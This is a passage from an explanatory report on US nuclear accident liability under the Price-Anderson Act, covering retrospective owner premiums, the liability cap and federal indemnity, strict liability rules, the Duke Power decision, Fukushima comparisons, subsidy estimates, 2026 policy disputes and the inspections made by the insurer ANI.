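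The study concluded that seven of the eight companies could afford a maximum yearly payment of between $20 million and $50 million per reactor. The ceiling was then $20.5 million. It has since risen only with inflation, to $24.7 million, which is still near the bottom of that range.

The exception was FirstEnergy, but that result appears to come from an error. In the 2021 draft sent to the NRC's commissioners, a payment of $5 million for each of FirstEnergy's four reactors, or $20 million in all, reduces the company's cash flow by $340 million. The cash flow before the payment is based on the net income FirstEnergy reported, while the cash flow after it is based on a much lower net income that the consultants recalculated from pre-tax earnings. If both had used the same net income, even a payment of $20 million per reactor would have reduced cash flow only from $325 million to about $271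 million. The draft's figures for PG&E are also odd, because the company's cash flow rises as it pays more.

Even with those errors corrected, the study is only modest evidence. Arceneaux and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a single year, and a company that can manage one payment may not manage several in a row. They also note that the eight companies may not represent the whole industry and that some of the measures are arbitrary. PG&E and the Tennessee Valley Authority had interest coverage below 2 before paying anything. The study does support the conclusion that most owners could make a payment at the current ceiling in an otherwise normal year.

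A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90 per cent of the time and sells its electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour brings in about $315 million a year, so a payment of $24.7 million is about 8 per cent of its revenue. But by May 2012, a little over a year after the Fukushima accident, Japan had shut down every one of its reactors. If the United States did the same, owners would have to pay for the accident while their plants earned nothing. They would still have to pay their staff and might have to buy electricity elsewhere for their customers.

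The NRC's study kept each company's revenue unchanged, so it did not test a long national shutdown. The NRC can let an owner of several reactors postpone part of a payment, with interest, if paying in full would cause undue hardship to the company or its customers. An owner with only one reactor does not qualify on those grounds. In a long national shutdown, many owners could need help at once, and the federal guarantee would become the main source of money. The second layer is much more dependable after an accident that leaves the other plants running.

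### Fewer reactors, and smaller ones

The number of operating reactors fell from 110 in 1996 to 94 in 2020, but the maximum payout still rose in dollars because the NRC kept adjusting the premiums for inflation. According to the Congressional Research Service, the owners of the 102 reactors in the plan in February 2018 could together have been charged about $1.9 billion a year. By 2025 the plan had 95 reactors, and their owners could be charged $2.3 billion a year. Inflation adjustments only preserve the real value of each reactor's premium, so with 7 per cent fewer reactors, the whole layer is worth about 7 per cent less in real terms.

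Owners would also pay more per reactor if the fleet shrank. With 70 reactors, the $10 billion accident would cost them $136 million per reactor instead of $100 million. With 60, the charge would slightly exceed the basic maximum, and owners would also owe the surcharge. Closed reactors usually leave the plan because the NRC grants exemptions as their owners dismantle them.

New reactors could rebuild the layer, but many of the planned ones are small, and they may add little or nothing to it. The rules depend on each reactor's electrical capacity:

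- A reactor of 100 megawatts or more normally counts as one reactor, however large it is. A 100-megawatt unit therefore owes as much as a 1,200-megawatt one.
- Two or more reactors on one site count as a single reactor if each has a capacity of 100 to 300 megawatts and they total no more than 1,300 megawatts.
- A reactor below 100 megawatts is outside the second layer altogether. It neither pays in nor has the other owners' money behind it.

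Congress added the rule for groups of reactors in 2005. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a plant with six 120-megawatt reactors, whose owner would owe at most $165.9 million instead of $995.6 million. The rule makes sense if the aim is to treat a 720-megawatt plant like one conventional reactor of similar size.

The 100-megawatt threshold is harder to defend. NuScale, an American reactor developer, has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors, or 462 megawatts in all. Because each reactor is below the threshold, the plant would owe nothing to the second layer, while a plant with a single 100-megawatt reactor would owe up to $165.9 million.

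Small power reactors need only primary insurance. The required amount is $185 per kilowatt of heat output, multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2 that rises with the nearby population, with a minimum of $4.5 million and a maximum of $74 million. A reactor producing 250 megawatts of heat would need about $46 million of coverage in a thinly populated area and the full $74 million near a large city. One policy can cover all the reactors on a site. The government indemnifies these plants above their insurance, up to a total of $560 million.

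Rule changes in 2026 left this arrangement in place. The American Nuclear Society (2026) reported in March that the NRC had completed Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for advanced reactors. At the same time, the NRC extended its insurance rules to reactors licensed under Part 53 but kept the dollar amounts and the 100-megawatt threshold the same. It has also proposed Part 57, a faster licensing route for very small reactors, and took comments on it until 15 June, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*. Reactors below 100 megawatts would remain outside the second layer unless the insurance rules changed too. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2025 that the NRC had been studying higher cover for them.

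Small plants may still have trouble finding insurance. Rispoli (2026), in *Insuring Small Modular Nuclear Reactors*, warns that insurers' limited capacity, more than reactor design, could delay new projects. Rispoli works for an insurance broker and urges developers to hire an experienced broker early, but the concern is plausible because there are few nuclear insurers. A fleet of mostly small reactors would also rely more on government indemnity, which the second layer was meant to replace.

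### Whether a shared bill makes owners watch one another

One argument for the second layer is that it should improve safety. Since every owner pays for an accident at any plant, each has a financial reason to find out which plants are badly run and press their managers to improve. Owners also understand reactors better than most insurers do.

The premiums do not depend on how safe a plant is. In 2019, ANI charged owners a flat $30,000 a year per reactor for administering the layer and covering the first defaults. After an accident, the owner of the best-run reactor would owe the same as the owner of the worst-run one. The provision that creates the layer also gives owners no right to inspect one another's plants or to charge more for a dangerous one.

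A rough calculation shows how weak the incentive is. Suppose each reactor has a one in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that uses up the entire layer. The owner of a single reactor would then pay an average of about $156,000 a year for accidents at the other 94 reactors, but less than $1,700 for accidents at its own. Halving the risk at its own plant would save it about $830 a year in expected premiums and save the other owners about $78,000 combined.

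The same problem discourages owners from monitoring each other's reactors. Halving the risk at someone else's reactor would be worth about $830 a year to the owner of one reactor and $16,600 to the owner of 20. Neither amount would cover an inspector's salary, so each owner would rather leave the work to the others. Owners could share the cost through a joint inspection body, but halving the risk at a reactor would still save all of them together only about $79,000 a year. These figures would be ten times larger if accidents were ten times more likely, but most of the benefit would still go to others.

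Owners have much stronger reasons than the shared bill to care about one another's safety. A serious accident could turn the public against nuclear power and lead the government to close other plants, costing their owners hundreds of millions of dollars a year in lost revenue per reactor. After Three Mile Island, when the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to evaluate plants, an owner's largest possible payment into the second layer was only $5 million per reactor, or about $18 million in 2019 dollars. The shared bill may have added to the pressure for mutual oversight, but it was probably not the main cause.

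## The limit on liability and the government's role above it

The insurers and the reactor owners would together pay about $16.3 billion after the worst accident, and the law bars anyone from collecting more from them. The federal government does not guarantee the rest, though people often assume it does. Large operating reactors have had no government indemnity since 1982.

### Cap, indemnity, reinsurance and promise

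A liability limit, or cap, restricts what courts can make companies pay. If an accident does $30 billion of damage and the limit is $16.3 billion, nobody owes the other $13.7 billion. An indemnity is a promise made in advance to give money to whoever is liable. With federal reinsurance, the government would promise insurers to cover part of their losses. Congress can also promise to consider helping, which gives victims no right to any particular sum.

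| Arrangement | When it has applied to large reactors |
|---|---|
| Cap on liability | Since 1957; $560 million until 1982, about $16.3 billion now |
| Federal indemnity | 1957 to November 1982, up to $500 million |
| Federal reinsurance | Never under the Price-Anderson Act; a separate law has covered terrorism losses since 2002 |
| Promise to consider further relief | Since 1975, with a fuller procedure since 1988 |

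The government's indemnity began to shrink in 1966, though many histories give the date as 1975. Arceneaux and colleagues explain that amendments passed in 1965 reduced the indemnity by a dollar for every dollar of private insurance above $60 million. When the insurers raised their limit to $74 million in 1966, the government's share fell to $486 million. It had fallen to $435 million by 1975, when Congress created the second layer, and by 1982 the reactor owners' promised payments had replaced the rest.

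The total stayed at $560 million for 25 years. In 2019 dollars, it was worth about $5 billion when Congress chose it and $1.48 billion by 1982.

The Act set the government's charge for its indemnity at $30 a year for each 1,000 kilowatts of heat output. A reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat would have paid $90,000 a year for $500 million of cover, or 18 cents per $1,000. ANI now charges about $2.20 per $1,000 for the primary layer. Cover above that layer should cost less, since fewer accidents reach it, but the government's rate did not depend on a plant's location or safety record.

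Arceneaux and colleagues put the government's indemnity for a large operating reactor at zero. The Congressional Research Service still describes the NRC as protecting reactor owners against awards above the liability limit, but zero makes more sense because owners are not liable for anything above the limit.

In 1975 Congress added a promise that if damage exceeded the limit, it would "take whatever action is deemed necessary and appropriate" to protect the public. In 1988 it adopted the goal of "full and prompt compensation" and set out a procedure. But a future Congress would still have to vote for the money, and today's Congress cannot bind it to do so.

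### Who still has an indemnity

Many smaller operators kept the government's protection. The table uses figures that Arceneaux and colleagues compiled in 2021.

| Licensee | Insurance required | Government indemnity |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactors below 100 megawatts | $4.5 million to $74 million | $486 million to $500 million |
| Most research reactors under 10 megawatts of heat | $1 million to $2.5 million | $500 million |
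| Reactors run by federal agencies | None | $500 million |
| Reactors at non-profit universities | None | $500 million, above the first $250,000 |
| Plutonium fuel plants | $200 million | $360 million |

The dollar-for-dollar rule from 1965 explains the last line. A plutonium plant must carry $140 million more insurance than the original $60 million, so its indemnity is $140 million less than the original $500 million. Under the same rule, when the NRC allows the owner of a closed large reactor to leave the second layer and cut its insurance to $100 million, the government becomes responsible again, for up to $460 million.

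The government's largest indemnity covers the contractors that run the Energy Department's nuclear sites. It has been $16.6 billion per accident since 2023, and the government pays from the first dollar. Congress required it in these contracts in 1988, when it raised the amount from $500 million to $9.43 billion.

These contractors risk none of their own money on liability claims, so Congress gave the Department of Energy other ways to make them careful. It can fine them for breaking safety rules, but it cannot fine a non-profit contractor more than the fees the contractor earns in a year. Employees and directors can face criminal penalties for deliberate violations. The department's *Price-Anderson Act* (2023), a report to Congress, recommended keeping the indemnity and extending it to more work abroad. The department has its own interest in the indemnity, which it needs to attract contractors.

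### Whose insurance pays, and when victims must prove fault

The international nuclear liability treaties require legal channelling, under which only the plant's operator can be liable. The United States uses economic channelling. Victims can still sue a reactor designer or a valve maker, and a court can find that company liable, but the operator's insurance and the second layer pay the damages. After Three Mile Island, the same cover protected the plant's owners, designers, maintenance contractors and equipment makers.

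The drawback of this arrangement is that a supplier whose faulty part causes a disaster does not pay for the harm to the public. It may lose customers, but the threat of lawsuits gives it little reason to be more careful.

How far the protection extends is uncertain, because it applies only to a "nuclear incident", meaning an event that causes injury, illness, property damage or loss of use. In 2015 a federal appeals court cleared the way for a jury award of nearly $1 billion to neighbours of the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado. The neighbours had relied on state nuisance law and had not proved a nuclear incident. ANI worries that other plaintiffs will do the same to avoid the Act and its limit on liability. Arceneaux and colleagues call the ruling narrow and its effects unknown.

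The Act makes operators strictly liable, so that victims don't have to prove fault, only after an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. The NRC must find that a substantial amount of radiation or radioactive material has escaped from the site, and that it has caused or will probably cause substantial harm to people or property outside the site. Writers often say, incorrectly, that strict liability under the Act covers every accident.

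Defendants must then give up most of their legal defences. They cannot argue that they took proper care, that the victim was partly to blame, or that they have immunity as a charity or a public body. They also cannot argue that a claim came too late if the victim sued within three years of learning about the injury and its cause. At first this protection against late-claim arguments ended ten years after the accident, so it did not help people whose cancer took longer to appear. Congress extended the period to 20 years in 1975 and removed the time limit in 1988.

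Even after an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, victims must show that the radiation caused their injury or loss. For a disease as common as cancer, this can be harder than proving fault.

The NRC decided in 1980 that Three Mile Island was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so the most serious accident at an American nuclear power plant did not trigger the waiver. The insurers had paid evacuation costs without asking for proof of fault, but in 1995 a federal appeals court ruled that people who sued over illness had to show that the operator had exceeded federal limits on the public's exposure to radiation.

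Most federal courts have followed that ruling. A few have applied state law or the stricter federal principle that operators should keep doses as low as they reasonably can. Arceneaux and colleagues say that the special rule for extraordinary occurrences now matters less, because almost all states have adopted strict liability. That seems too optimistic wherever a court uses the federal dose limits, since a person harmed by a permitted release would still lose the case.

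### The challenge in the Supreme Court

In the 1970s Duke Power was building two nuclear plants in North and South Carolina. Forty people who lived nearby, an environmental group and a labour organisation asked a federal court to strike down the liability limit. They argued that Congress had taken away their right to full damages without giving them enough in return, and that the $560 million figure bore no rational relation to the harm an accident could do. They also argued that the limit encouraged carelessness and made the plants' neighbours bear the cost of a benefit the whole country enjoyed. The trial court agreed in 1977.

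The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). No accident had happened, so the Court first had to decide whether the neighbours had suffered any injury that entitled them to sue. Chief Justice Warren Burger held that they had, because the plants' normal operation would warm nearby lakes and release small amounts of radiation. He also accepted the trial court's finding that Duke would probably not have built the plants without the Act. This finding helped the neighbours establish their right to sue, but it also weakened their case, because it showed that the limit served Congress's aim of encouraging private companies to build reactors.

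Burger treated the limit as ordinary economic regulation, which courts uphold unless it is arbitrary or irrational. He reasoned that Congress had to choose some figure, had chosen one that an accident was very unlikely to exceed, and had promised to act if one did. He did not think the limit would make operators careless, because they still had to satisfy the NRC and could lose their own plants in an accident.

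Burger thought victims had received a fair substitute for the lost right to full damages. Ordinary law would have let them sue for all their losses, but the company might have gone bankrupt or escaped liability. The Act gave them an assured fund and, after a severe radioactive release, a much easier case to prove. He rejected the complaint about unequal treatment for the same reasons.

No justice dissented, but three of the nine agreed only with the result because they thought the Court should not have decided the constitutional question. The ruling lets Congress cap liability but does not settle whether the cap is good policy, and much of its reasoning depends on how likely a very large accident is.

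### Fukushima and the American limit

In March 2011 an earthquake and a tsunami about 45 feet high cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the cores of three reactors overheated and melted. Arceneaux and colleagues put the damage at more than $200 billion in 2011 dollars, about twelve times the American liability limit for one accident.

Victims of an American accident could not claim for everything counted in the $200 billion. That figure includes help for evacuees and the cleanup of land outside the plant, but also the cost of replacing electricity from idled reactors and the harm to Japan's reputation. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damage to the public exceeded $90 billion, which is probably closer to what a US court would consider.

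The limit is also uncertain when several reactors fail together. The Congressional Research Service's figure of $47.8 billion for three reactors treats each failure as a separate incident. But the Act defines a nuclear incident as "any occurrence" that causes harm, and a court might treat a tsunami that damages all three as a single occurrence. The table shows how much of each dollar of loss the private money would cover.

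| Damage | If the accident counts once ($16.3 billion) | If each reactor counts ($47.8 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 8 cents | 24 cents |
| $90 billion | 18 cents | 53 cents |

Japanese law did not cap liability, so the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), was liable for all the damage. It could not pay, and two months after the accident it accepted the government's conditions for support. These required it to compensate victims without an upper limit, cut its costs as far as it could, and cooperate with an independent panel examining its management.

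The government then created an institution to speed up the payments. Every power company with a nuclear plant contributed, and the government supplied 5 trillion yen (about $60 billion) in special bonds, which the institution could cash when it needed money. Those bonds alone were worth almost four times the American limit.

Japan therefore ended up with something like the American second layer, but its government had to design it during a disaster. Unlimited liability kept TEPCO responsible for the whole bill but did not provide the money to pay it.

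Arceneaux and colleagues do not expect an American accident to be as costly as Fukushima. They collected estimates of the worst accidents at five American plants from the owners' licence renewal applications. The estimated damage outside the site ranged from about $6 billion at one of the reactors at Nine Mile Point, in rural New York, to $56.8 billion at Fermi 2 in Michigan. At three of the five plants, it exceeded the $13.4 billion limit then in force.

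### What happens when claims exceed the limit

The Act sets out a procedure for an accident of that size:

1. The NRC investigates the causes and the extent of the damage and reports to Congress and the courts.
2. The federal trial court for the area hears the claims. Congress arranged this in 1988, after Three Mile Island had led to more than 150 cases in various courts.
3. At the request of an insurer, the government or another interested party, the court decides whether claims may exceed the limit. If so, it restricts further payments.
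4. The court approves a plan that divides the money between injuries, property damage and illnesses that may not appear for years.
5. The President sends Congress an estimate of the damage, proposals for finding more money, and plans for compensating everyone with a valid claim.
6. Congress decides whether to pay, how much, and who should provide the money.

When courts divide the fund, any money they hold back for future cancer patients leaves less for families who are without a home now. In 1990 a presidential commission proposed having a single court settle the scientific questions common to all the claims, then holding simpler hearings for individuals. It also considered a special agency but thought it unreasonable to set one up for such an unlikely event. Congress held hearings on the proposals but took no further action.

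### What the cap is worth to the industry

Critics call the limit a subsidy. They reason that a severe accident could cost more than the limit, and that without it the plant's owner would have to pay the difference. A prudent owner would insure against that possibility, so the limit saves the owner the price of the insurance, even if no accident ever happens and the government spends nothing.

After Fukushima, it is hard to deny that the damage from an accident could exceed the limit. The claim that the owner would pay the excess if there were no limit is weaker, because no company can pay more than its assets and insurance. In his doctoral thesis, *The Economics of Nuclear Power*, Horst (2006) criticises earlier estimates of the limit's value for assuming that an owner without it would pay in full rather than go bankrupt. He also points out that an owner facing high enough liability would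 close the plant, so the limit cannot be worth more to the owner than the profits it would lose by closing.

The Act also requires reactor owners to help pay for accidents at other companies' reactors. Under ordinary law, the owner of a reactor in Texas would owe nothing for an accident in Pennsylvania. A fair calculation of the subsidy would subtract the expected cost of these payments.

In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell published an influential estimate. They wanted to know the chance of accidents of every size but had only two pieces of evidence. Insurers charged about $400,000 a year per reactor for cover up to $160 million, from which Dubin and Rothwell inferred expected claims of $280,000. The NRC had put the chance of a worst-case accident, with $10 billion of property damage, at about 8 in 10 million per reactor per year.

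They assumed that the losses followed a log-logistic distribution, a curve with a long tail of rare but very large accidents, and chose the version that fitted both figures. The yearly subsidy is then the average loss above the cap:

subsidy = ∫ P(L) dL, from the cap to the worst case

P(L) is the annual chance of an accident that does more than L dollars of damage. A lower cap, a larger worst case or a greater chance of severe accidents increases the subsidy.

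Dubin and Rothwell estimated the subsidy at about $60 million per reactor per year under the old $560 million liability cap and $22 million after Congress raised the cap in 1988. In 1998, Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their treatment of the insurance terms, which cut the figures to $13.3 million and $2.3 million. Horst then found that both papers had left a term out of the formula for the curve. Restoring it reduced the estimated subsidy to almost nothing. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office estimated the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor per year, less than 1 per cent of the cost of electricity from a new plant.

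| Estimate, per reactor per year | Under the $560 million cap | After the 1988 increase |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | $60 million | $22 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $13.3 million | $2.3 million |
| Horst, same method with the formula corrected | $33,000 | $3,000 |
| Horst, revised model with a $500 billion worst case | $5.1 million | $3.2 million |
| Congressional Budget Office | – | $600,000 |

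All the figures except the Congressional Budget Office's are in 1985 dollars.

Horst's $3,000 figure depends heavily on his assumptions, so it does not show that the cap is worthless to the industry. The calculation ignores any damage above $10 billion, and the 1988 cap was already about $7 billion, so it counts only the damage between those two amounts. The $10 billion also excluded deaths and illness. When Horst raised the worst case to $500 billion and revised the model of the insurance market, the figure rose about a thousandfold. He chose the $500 billion arbitrarily, to see how much the worst case mattered.

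The corrected curve also implies an implausibly high accident rate. It gives each reactor a 6.8 per cent chance per year of an accident that does more than $1 million of damage outside the site, which would mean six or seven such accidents a year across the country's 95 reactors. This is probably because premiums are a poor measure of the losses insurers expect, especially when ANI later refunds most of the money. Horst's revised model allows for the refunds and assumes a much lower chance of an accident, about 1 in 1,750.

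A rougher method does not use insurance premiums. The owner of Fermi 2 estimated the chance of its $56.8 billion accident at 7.2 in a million per year. The damage above the $13.4 billion limit would be $43.4 billion, so the average uncovered loss is about $312,000 a year. The same calculation gives about $31,000 for the Waterford plant in Louisiana and nothing for Nine Mile Point. These figures leave out other severe accidents and rely on the owners' estimates of the odds.

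An estimate based on the world's accident record is much larger. Power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and had two accidents of the highest severity, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which is about one per 10,000 reactor-years. If an American reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of doing $200 billion of damage, the average loss above today's limit would be about $18 million a year, or about 6 per cent of what a large reactor might earn from selling electricity.

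Most of the gap between these results comes from the assumed odds of an accident. American owners can fairly object to counting Chernobyl, which was a very different kind of reactor. Fukushima is harder to dismiss, because 19 of the 31 American boiling-water reactors operating when Arceneaux and colleagues wrote had the same basic reactor and containment design. Since the accident, the NRC has required better vents and more backup equipment. Two accidents are too few to give a reliable rate, so the subsidy could plausibly be trivial or large enough to affect whether a company builds a plant.

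### Whether the cap is a good bargain

The best argument for the Price-Anderson system is that victims could get more from it than from ordinary law. If an owner with one plant and $3 billion in other assets had a $20 billion accident, victims might get $3.5 billion through bankruptcy court, including the insurance. The Act would provide $16.3 billion, although the plant owners' share would arrive over several years.

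Supporters say this larger fund depends on the limit on liability. John Quattrocchi of ANI told a Senate hearing in 2002 that without a limit, very few utilities, if any, would accept responsibility for accidents at other companies' plants. He compared the limit to one leg of a three-legged stool.

His argument supports a ceiling on what the other owners pay, but it does not justify also releasing the company that had the accident from further liability. Congress could keep the ceiling of $165.9 million per reactor for everyone else and let victims pursue the responsible company for its remaining assets. Insurers would not need a cap on that company's liability, because the policy already limits their loss to $500 million. Prompt payment does not depend on the cap either, because the insurers have a policy and a claims service ready before the accident.

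The case for limiting the responsible company's liability has to rest on the need for investment. Without a limit, large power companies may refuse to risk their whole business on one reactor. Several said in the 1950s that they would refuse, and although they had an interest in saying so, the threat was credible enough for Congress to act on it. The argument is weaker for a company that keeps each plant in a separate subsidiary, since bankruptcy law may already protect the parent.

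Opponents of the limit worry that it makes owners less careful. If an owner's liability is the same for a $20 billion accident as for a $200 billion one, liability gives it no reason to spend money on preventing the smaller accident from becoming the larger one. Arceneaux and colleagues acknowledge this moral hazard. Bankruptcy creates the same problem by limiting what an owner can pay, so removing the liability limit would most strengthen the incentives of owners rich enough to pay much more than they now would.

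Owners have other reasons to be careful, since an accident can destroy a plant worth billions. After a near-accident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the NRC fined the owner about $6 million, while replacement electricity and repairs reportedly cost the owner hundreds of millions. In some cases in Horst's model, a lower liability limit leads to more spending on safety because the regulator can make owners spend what they save on liability, though this works only if the regulator knows what to require.

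The strongest objection to the limit is that it legally protects the companies from paying for damage that victims may then have to bear. American home and business insurance policies exclude nuclear accidents, so a family living near a plant cannot simply buy its own protection. If damage reached $200 billion and the accident counted as one incident, the family would recover about 8 per cent of its loss unless Congress voted for more. Congress might well be generous after a national disaster, but victims have no enforceable right to that money.

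### Disputes in 2026

In *Nuclear Power: A Free Market Approach*, published by the American Institute for Economic Research, Bradley (2026) calls for Congress to repeal the Act and leave insurance and safety standards to private companies. Bradley argues that the cap encouraged utilities to build large reactors before they understood the risks, and that it gave control of safety to federal regulators, who demanded costly overdesign. Without the cap, Bradley contends, companies would have waited for better information and settled on fewer designs.

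This argument has some historical support, since utilities in the 1950s said they would not go ahead without protection. But a bankrupt owner would still be unable to pay after repeal, and a company with few assets might build a risky plant anyway. If the government also gave up safety regulation, the public would depend on insurers who can cover only a small part of the worst loss.

Repeal would also conflict with an international treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage. The treaty normally requires legal channelling, but it lets the United States keep its own system as long as that system preserves certain features of the Act. These include strict liability after accidents that cause substantial off-site damage, and a minimum of about $1.4 billion of cover for a civilian power plant.

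Congress has shown little interest in repealing the Act. In 2021 the NRC recommended extending it for only ten years rather than the usual twenty, mainly because companies were starting to deploy new kinds of reactor, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). Congress instead extended it for about forty years.

Foreign investors are less sure that the Act protects them. In March 2026, Japan agreed to provide $40 billion for small modular reactors in Tennessee and Alabama as part of a deal to lower American tariffs. By July the project had stalled because Japanese lenders feared they might be liable for an accident, according to a Financial Times story excerpted in nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026). American officials had told the state-owned Japan Bank for International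 Cooperation and other lenders that they would not be liable, but this assurance was not legally binding, and making it so could take months or years. Guo Qian (2026), writing for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, notes that Fukushima has made Japan very sensitive to liability for nuclear projects abroad.

The Act's terms already protect these lenders well. The operator's cover extends to anyone who may be liable, and the cap applies to all of them together. But economic channelling allows victims to sue a lender, and the Rocky Flats case shows that some claims may fall outside the Act. Protection also depends on the size of the reactors. For units below 100 megawatts, insurance and government indemnity together stop at $560 million, the same total that Congress chose in 1957.

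## What the insurer's engineers inspect and how this differs from the regulator's work

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) pays the first $500 million of claims against a large nuclear plant, so it sends engineers to look for conditions that could lead to claims. Outsiders rarely see what the engineers find, but some of it appears in *Groundwater at TVA Nuclear Plants* (2022), a review by the Office of the Inspector General of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company. The review describes two ANI recommendations that TVA had left open for seven years.

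### An ANI recommendation from start to finish

In 2015, for example, ANI recommended that TVA set up a programme to monitor the tell-tale drains at Sequoyah, a plant in Tennessee with two reactors. These small pipes with valves show whether the deep pool of water where used fuel cools is leaking. Staff who check them regularly can catch a leak before contaminated water spreads through the ground.

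ANI's right to inspect comes from the insurance contract. The model policy in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules (2022) lets the insurers inspect the plant and examine its books and records "at any time", provided the inspection relates to the insurance. ANI visits plants periodically. American Nuclear Insurers' web page *Engineering* describes a staff of engineers, people with experience of running plants, and health physicists, who specialise in protecting people from radiation. One group inspects reactors and covers emergency planning and the transport of radioactive material. Another handles workers' exposure and releases to the environment. A third deals with fire protection, closed plants and new designs.

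In *The Atomic Effect* (2026), a podcast by the insurance broker WTW, Seth Breitmaier, who directs that third group, listed the programmes the inspectors review. The table pairs each programme with the kind of claim it could lead to.

| Programme | A claim that could follow |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of releases and the environment | Neighbours blame the plant's routine emissions for their illnesses |
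| Groundwater protection | A slow leak contaminates land or wells outside the site |
| Waste handling and shipping | Material escapes from a store or a damaged lorry |
| Fire protection | Smoke carries radioactive material beyond the fence |
| Emergency response | Families claim the cost of leaving home |
| Workers' radiation protection | A contractor's employee blames the plant for a cancer |

ANI has no financial interest in a fire that destroys a generator but releases no radioactive material, even though the owner's loss can be very large. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the plants' property insurer, covers that loss.

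TVA entered the problem behind ANI's Sequoyah recommendation, LR 15-02, in its own fault-tracking system, where it stayed. In 2021 ANI found that TVA had made no progress and said that the open recommendation was affecting the plant's rating, which helps determine its premium. An employee in TVA's insurance office told the Inspector General that a recommendation generally adds $40,000 to $90,000 a year to the premium once ANI counts it in the rating.

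The other recommendation concerned Watts Bar, also in Tennessee, where ANI wanted a formal programme for inspecting the inside of the tanks that hold refuelling water. The steps TVA took in 2015 and 2016 did not satisfy ANI, and the recommendation raised the plant's premium in 2020. ANI then changed the recommendation's status from "rated" to "pending", so it no longer affects the premium but could do so again. TVA's insurance staff attributed the change to more contact with ANI and fuller answers. ANI may have had good technical reasons to accept those answers, but it removed the charge before TVA had inspected the tanks. The plant's licensing staff did not expect to inspect them until after 2025.

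The Inspector General examined 120 findings and recommendations about groundwater from several sources, and these two were the oldest still open. After seeing the draft report, TVA quickly extended its sampling at Sequoyah, improved its records of leak rates there, and promised a final decision on the Watts Bar tanks. The insurer had made its requests for seven years, with a surcharge in at least some of them, and had achieved less than this one critical report from TVA's own Inspector General. This is only one company, and a federally owned one, but it shows that an operator can decline ANI's advice for a long time at little cost.

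ANI does have a much harsher penalty. Under the model policy, an inspector who finds a condition that seems "unduly dangerous" can ask the operator to correct it immediately. If the operator refuses, ANI can suspend cover for the operator and anyone else it considers responsible by notifying them and the federal regulator. The suspension begins at midnight on the regulator's next business day after it receives the notice and lasts until ANI confirms in writing that the danger has gone. Suppliers who had nothing to do with the problem stay covered.

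A large reactor cannot legally operate without financial protection, so suspension would probably force it to shut down. (The model text names the Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress abolished in the 1970s, so current policies may word the clause differently.) Such a severe threat is of little use for everyday problems such as disagreements over drain checks, where ANI has to rely on persuasion and the premium.

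### Why routine exposure matters so much to a liability insurer

Catastrophes make up little of what ANI can expect to pay in an average year, although Congress wrote the Price-Anderson Act with them in mind. If each of the country's 94 operating reactors had a one in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that used up the full $500 million, the average cost for the whole fleet would be about $470,000 a year. From 1957 to 2018, the pools spent an average of about $7 million a year on claims unrelated to Three Mile Island, most of it on lawyers and experts. These ordinary claims would cost more even if severe accidents were ten times as likely.

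John Quattrocchi, then ANI's head of underwriting, told a Senate subcommittee that almost all of these claims alleged harm from "little or no documented radiation exposure" and that few came from an identifiable event (*Testimony of John L. Quattrocchi*, 2002). The cost of defending a claim often had no relation to the size of the alleged dose. A tiny release can therefore be nearly as expensive for ANI as a much larger one if enough people sue over it.

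Radiation lawsuits multiplied after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but ANI's engineers had already seen the risk. In *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in Reducing Occupational Radiation Exposure*, a paper for a 1978 conference, Forbes (1980) wrote that claims over routine exposure at work were becoming a more realistic source of losses for the pools. ANI's inspectors at the time concentrated on how plants organised and managed their radiation protection, to complement the government's inspections.

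ANI also said openly that its inspections were meant to protect the insurers. A 1988 paper on inspecting smaller customers, such as waste processors and the laundries that wash contaminated work clothes, gave the fundamental goal as protecting the pool members' assets (*ANI (American Nuclear Insurers) Support and Research Facility Nuclear Liability Insurance Inspection*). An older page on ANI's website, *Engineering for Safety*, likewise explained that inspections protect the member companies and their reinsurers. Safety is a means to that end, and usually a good one, because preventing an injury also prevents a valid claim for it.

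Record keeping matters because claims can arise decades after exposure. Suppose a contractor's welder works at a plant in 1995, develops leukaemia in 2030 and sues. The operator will need the readings from the badge that measured the welder's external dose and the results of bioassays, which are tests for radioactive material inside the body. It may also need air samples and training records. Records showing a low dose would give ANI a strong defence, but if the records are missing, a jury may have to choose between rival experts' guesses about the dose.

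The NRC requires dose records too, but its inspectors mainly check whether the plant is complying with the limits now. ANI has to consider how the same records will serve as evidence in court decades later. Complete records can also help a claimant if they show the dose was high.

Breitmaier summed up ANI's aims as making claims less likely and making sure ANI can defend against them. The tell-tale drains serve both purposes, since regular checks catch leaks early and provide evidence of when the leaks began. Other work, such as proving that a worker received a low dose, helps only with the defence.

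Breitmaier's list leaves out much of what worries a safety regulator. The NRC wants to know whether the emergency pumps would start, whether the backup generators would run and whether the operators could handle a loss of power. Failures of that kind melted the reactor cores at Fukushima. Breitmaier called his list only a "good slice" of the work, and ANI also reviews operating events and planned changes to plants. But at existing reactors, ANI seems to check mostly radiation protection and releases, and to look much less at how a severe accident might start.

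### How the Engineering Rating Factor changes the premium

The Engineering Rating Factor adjusts each site's premium for its operating performance. According to Arceneaux and colleagues, the main kinds of operating history ANI considers are releases to the environment, the plant's record with the regulator, and abnormal events. ANI compares each reactor with all the others it insures and applies a credit or a charge.

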